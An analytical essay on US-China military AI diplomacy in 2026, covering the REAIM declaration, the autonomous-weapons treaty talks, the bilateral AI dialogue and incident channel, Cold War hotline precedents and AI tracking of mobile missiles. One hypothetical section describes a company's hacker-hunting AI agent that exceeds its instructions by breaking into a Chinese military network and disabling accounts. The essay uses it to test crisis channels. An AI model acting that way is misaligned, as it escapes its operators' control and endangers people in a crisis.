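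Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Its 20 points included training, clear chains of command and human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan, but it is still shorter than the list from Seoul. Several delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

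China's delegation leader, Li Chijiang, said in Spain that weapon systems must always remain under human control. He also urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", which is hard to reconcile with Flournoy's wish for American dominance in parts of military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* pairs his remarks with an explanation of both countries' decisions by Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily. Jin thinks China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead, and wanted room to catch up, while the United States wanted to protect that lead. He adds that neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. Jin was not speaking for the government, but his account fits the suspicion that a rival proposes rules to preserve its own advantage.

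### The talks on autonomous weapons

A separate, older effort concerns weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier treaty that would ban any of these weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and would restrict the rest.

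On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. Any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

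In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

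China's position is less clear. In October 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", which lets China delay indefinitely. Bruun and colleagues report that China abstained on a resolution about these weapons that December, while the United States voted against it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, includes China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in Geneva. Flournoy's doubts about Chinese restraint may still prove right, since diplomatic statements don't show what the Chinese military will do, but the United States has lately opposed a treaty more openly than China has.

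Even a strong treaty might do little about inadvertent escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) points out that the treaty talks mainly concern violations of the law of war, and much less the nuclear risks. Conventional and nuclear forces often share sensors and networks. A drone could lawfully destroy a military radar without harming civilians, and the other side could still conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

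### Flournoy's penalties

Flournoy published her essay on October 24, 2023, eight months after the first version of the declaration and just before the second, but she mentions neither. She builds instead on the 2021 agreement among 193 countries, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. This nonbinding text mostly concerns civilian matters such as education, health and culture. It has no chapter on military use, and its closest statement on the subject is that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. China was among the 193 countries, but the United States was not, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

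Flournoy goes much further than UNESCO on enforcement. She wants the United States and its allies "on the same page", and countries that agree on norms to threaten violators with "severe costs", including economic sanctions, expulsion from international forums, and prosecution. In extreme cases, a state could face military action in retaliation for the harm it has done.

Suppose China and the United States have both accepted the November declaration and Flournoy's penalties. During a standoff near Taiwan, a Chinese patrol drone fires on a Philippine coast guard ship and kills six sailors. Beijing says the drone malfunctioned.

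The declaration does not forbid accidents. China would have broken it only by neglecting its duties, for instance by testing the drone too little or fitting it with inadequate safeguards, and the text doesn't define adequate testing or safeguards. The surviving sailors could not tell whether a person or a program had fired. The evidence would be in Chinese computer logs and test records, which outsiders have no right to see under the declaration. Investigators might soon prove whose drone it was, but not why it fired, especially if someone had tampered with its data.

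Sanctions could wait for an investigation, but a threat of military action would put pressure on everyone before the facts were known. The Arms Control Association warns that an accident during a tense standoff can look like the start of a larger attack. Preparations to punish it would strengthen that impression. China would also have good reason to hide the malfunction or claim that the drone had acted on orders. A hotline works best when a government can admit a mistake without inviting an attack. Expelling China from the forum would remove one of the places where it could explain itself.

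The same penalties would apply to the United States. If an enemy tricked an American image-recognition tool into selecting a civilian vehicle as a target, as Flournoy fears, the US government would want time to show that it had been deceived and would hardly consider military action a fair response.

Penalties make more sense when a violation is deliberate and easy to prove, as when a government openly sells a weapon it had promised not to export. A rule without penalties may also do little to restrain anyone. But Flournoy does not separate deliberate violations from accidents, and a threat of force would be most dangerous after an accident.

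Her precedent for prosecution is the 2014 American indictment of five Chinese hackers, officers of the People's Liberation Army accused of breaking into American companies. They were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Beijing denied the charges and suspended the two governments' working group on cyber issues. In September 2015, while the Obama administration was considering sanctions, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

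Pressure may therefore have helped produce a narrow agreement, but the indictment first closed a channel of the kind Flournoy wants to open. The indictment is also an imperfect model for AI, because the hackers left traces on American networks, where American investigators could find them, while most of the evidence about a faulty Chinese drone would be in China.

### Broad rules without China or narrow rules with it

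Rules that China has not endorsed can still help. A well-tested American drone is less likely to fire by mistake, and shared standards help allies who fight alongside American forces. But the United States no longer promotes the rules it wrote. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* raises the question of whether middle powers will carry the work forward if the great powers become more aloof. Even if they do, they can't make Chinese drones safer or tell an American commander what a Chinese drone is about to do.

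Narrow rules with China would address that danger more directly, but there are limits to what either power will accept. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a United Nations resolution on the risks of AI in NC3, and no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Just Security. Washington and Beijing have both endorsed human control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither would back a resolution on the risks of AI in the systems leading up to that decision.

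Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that governments still have no agreed definition of human control over nuclear use and no way to hold one another to it. He proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also proposes that military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. His colleagues at the Arms Control Association want autonomous weapons to deactivate themselves whenever they lose radio contact with their human controllers. This rule is clearer than a promise to take appropriate care, but it would prevent both militaries from using autonomous weapons when autonomy is most useful, which is when an enemy is jamming the radio.

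A modest rule that China follows does more to prevent a war that neither side wants than a long list of rules that it ignores, as long as the modest rule changes what the two militaries do. Reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations would do that without limiting any weapon. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on nuclear risks and AI when they met in Washington in September 2026.

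## The US–China AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the terms they published do not mention nuclear weapons. They also assigned the work to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The process began with Trump's state visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15. The presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear diplomacy, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Beijing uses it as much for politics and economics as for the military balance.

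The two governments also agreed in Beijing to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued such talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Washington a lasting reason to keep talking, but Chinese officials can also see what it hopes to learn and may reveal less.

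The first session took place on September 20 at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. Diplomats and White House staff had run the Geneva talks of 2024. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a trade report that covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

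Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and afterwards the two governments published nearly identical terms on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House promised the same two things but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

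The channel had apparently not been set up by November 11. Bessent told a dinner in New York that he hoped to build a risk-notification system with China and exchange standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Trump and Xi met again eight days later, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own position and reports no agreement on military decisions.

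Bessent described such an agreement on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but a military could satisfy the second by having a general approve an invasion and leaving every later decision to software. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions a written text.

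Bessent's account may well be accurate, since Chinese officials often call for human control of weapons. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence about nuclear decisions, so each can quote it to the other. By contrast, if the Chinese military fielded a fully autonomous weapon, an American diplomat might have only a television interview to cite.

### Who takes part

Both governments wrote in September of the "next exchange", so they apparently counted the New York session, held before the dialogue had a name, as the first. It is unclear whether a second round took place on time. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

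None of the officials named for the New York session came from the military. The armed forces have a separate track. China's September list includes their agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. Neither the Chinese list nor the White House's terms for the dialogue connect the memorandum to the AI channel.

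Putting economic officials in charge of the AI talks has some advantages. Both presidents want the trade talks to succeed, so these officials will keep meeting, and they already deal with many of the companies that build advanced models. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and finance ministries have no authority over drones or missile units.

### An AI agent in a command network

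Suppose an American security company runs an AI agent that hunts hackers for its clients. The agent follows an intruder to a server in China, breaks in and starts disabling accounts to shut the intruder out. The accounts belong to a network that the Chinese military uses to reach its missile units. No American official ordered this or knows about it. Chinese operators can see only that their messages have stopped getting through and that the cause is in the United States.

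The company's engineers might be the first Americans to notice, if they realize what the network is, and they would then need to know whom to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report.

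Even a prompt warning could go to the wrong office. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles AI, while Washington divides responsibility for it among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. If Bessent's staff called He Lifeng's, someone would still have to pass the message to the Chinese officers deciding whether an attack had begun.

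The American government could safely reveal when the agent entered the network, which internet addresses it was using and how to block it. It would be reluctant to explain which software flaw had let the agent in, since American intelligence might want to use it too. It would also hesitate to explain how it knew the network served missile units. The company might object to handing over its clients' names or the agent's instructions. Chinese investigators would most want these details.

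They would also have good reason to doubt the message. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same apology, and any logs it attached could be forged. An honest message sent in the first hour would have gaps, because the Americans would not yet know what had gone wrong.

The most useful warning would therefore include something China could check for itself, such as a promise that all traffic from the listed addresses would stop at 3:10 a.m. If the traffic stopped on time, the Chinese would know the sender controlled the agent, though not that the intrusion was an accident. They would also check whether American bombers and submarines were behaving normally.

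Two participants in the long-running Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published proposals on military AI shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that neither country let AI decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two militaries do not use the same term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

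Both proposals go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only the leader's decision. They would ban deliberate delegation, but they would not prevent the accident in the example, where the agent exceeded its instructions. They might even make such an accident harder to report, because an American official who reported it would be admitting that the country had crossed a red line. The rules would need an exception for accidents that a government reports quickly and helps to stop.

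Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other side treated it as an attack. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

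Her objection is weaker when the Americans are at fault, since a Chinese duty officer could accept a warning without the authority to answer it. It is much stronger if a Chinese agent gets into an American command network, because Washington would be waiting for a message that no Chinese official dared to send and might take the silence as a sign of guilt.

Regular meetings could settle some of this in advance. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. The body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, covering both military and civilian AI. The industry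 members matter in the example because the company has the logs.

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical value. They would adapt the existing defense channels to AI and leave accidents involving drones and other physical systems to those channels.

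China canceled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A body modeled on them could help the two sides handle an accident when relations are calm, but Beijing might suspend it during a dispute over Taiwan, when an accident would be most dangerous.

### The Cold War precedents

Flournoy wants Washington to discuss AI with Beijing as it discussed arms control with Moscow. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the 2026 agreements as confidence-building measures, which during the Cold War included the hotline of 1963 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. She argues that the 2026 agreements are not arms control, since they lack enforcement and verification and would not restrain either country's AI.

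During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin could take many hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year and first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when it made both governments' intentions clearer, including the hostile ones. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier planes were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his message with what the planes did. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria.

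The agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a more ordinary danger, the harassment between American and Soviet crews that had gone on for years. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Each navy gave several days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft, and officers met almost every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less frequent but did not end. In 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage.

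Neither measure limited the number of ships or missiles, and both survived long periods of hostility. To that extent they support Flournoy's view that rivals can reduce the risk of accidents while continuing to arm. But they followed frightening events that persuaded both governments of the danger, and AI has not yet caused a comparable scare between Washington and Beijing.

They also relied on things people could see. An American captain who complained about a Soviet destroyer could bring photographs to the annual meeting. The important evidence about the AI agent is inside a company's computers, and the same model might write advertisements for one customer and break into networks for another. Governments owned the warships and could discipline the captains, but private developers build most advanced AI. Once they publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with enough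 computing power can run it, so a government might have to answer for an agent it had never heard of.

China also views rules for safe military encounters differently than the Soviet Union did. Soviet warships operated close to American ones around the world, so both navies benefited from such rules. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, and Chinese officials have long objected that the rules make it safer for American ships and planes to come close. Agreement on AI might be easier in this respect, because an agent that went out of control could damage either country at home.

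### AI that tracks mobile missiles

A crisis channel helps when something has gone wrong, but Chinese planners also have reason to fear American AI that works as intended. Flournoy praises one such system, the missile-watching software that Rhombus Power, a firm she advised, supplies to US Strategic Command. Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could find the weapons China's deterrent depends on. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and upset the strategic balance.

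China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent works only if enough of them would survive an attack. It keeps some in silos and on submarines, and others on trucks that can hide in tunnels or move along roads. The trucks are hard to destroy because they can move after they are spotted. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour and the last satellite image is half an hour old, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers. If the image is five minutes old, the circle shrinks to about 35 square kilometers. AI can help narrow the search by analyzing images as they arrive, combining them with radar and intercepted signals, and predicting where a launcher will go next.

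Even very good tracking would not make a first strike safe. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States could find and destroy each one with a probability of 90 percent. On average ten would survive, and if the odds were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would be about one in 38,000. But they might not be independent, because software that learned to see through one type of camouflage could find every launcher that used it. Chinese planners cannot inspect the software, so they are likely to assume that the tracking is better than it is. They also have to consider that American missile defenses might stop some surviving missiles.

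China could respond by sending launchers out of their bases earlier in a crisis, keeping warheads on the missiles, or preparing to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. The Pentagon has judged for several years that China is working toward the last of these. Humans would still decide whether to launch, as the Lima statement requires, but they might have only minutes to decide, and a false warning would be more likely to end in war. American analysts might also see launchers leaving their bases and conclude that China was preparing to strike.

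The danger exists even if the United States has no plan to attack China's nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy the conventionally armed ones before they hit ships and air bases, and one advantage of AI that Flournoy emphasizes is finding launchers quickly. Chinese leaders who saw their DF-26s being destroyed might believe that the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear forces.

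Better tracking can also prevent a war. If analysts can tell a routine exercise from preparations for an attack, Washington has less reason to put its forces on alert when a few launchers move. A country that cannot hide its preparations has less to gain from a surprise attack. During the Cold War, satellites reassured both superpowers by letting them count each other's missile silos, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed not to interfere with satellites used to verify their arms treaties.

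Those satellites counted silos, which do not move, and the superpowers had enough other weapons to survive an attack on the silos. Commanders can often get enough warning from knowing that an unusual number of launchers have left their bases, but to destroy the launchers they need to know where each one is at that moment. The United States could reassure China somewhat by collecting only the information needed for warning, but it would give up an advantage in a conventional war, and China could not easily check that it was keeping to this limit.

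China's deterrent is becoming harder to destroy as it builds more missiles, so the stabilizing effects of better tracking may eventually outweigh the destabilizing ones. Until Chinese leaders are confident that enough of their missiles would survive, an American promise of human control will do little to reassure them, because a strike ordered by a president would destroy the same launchers as one ordered by AI.
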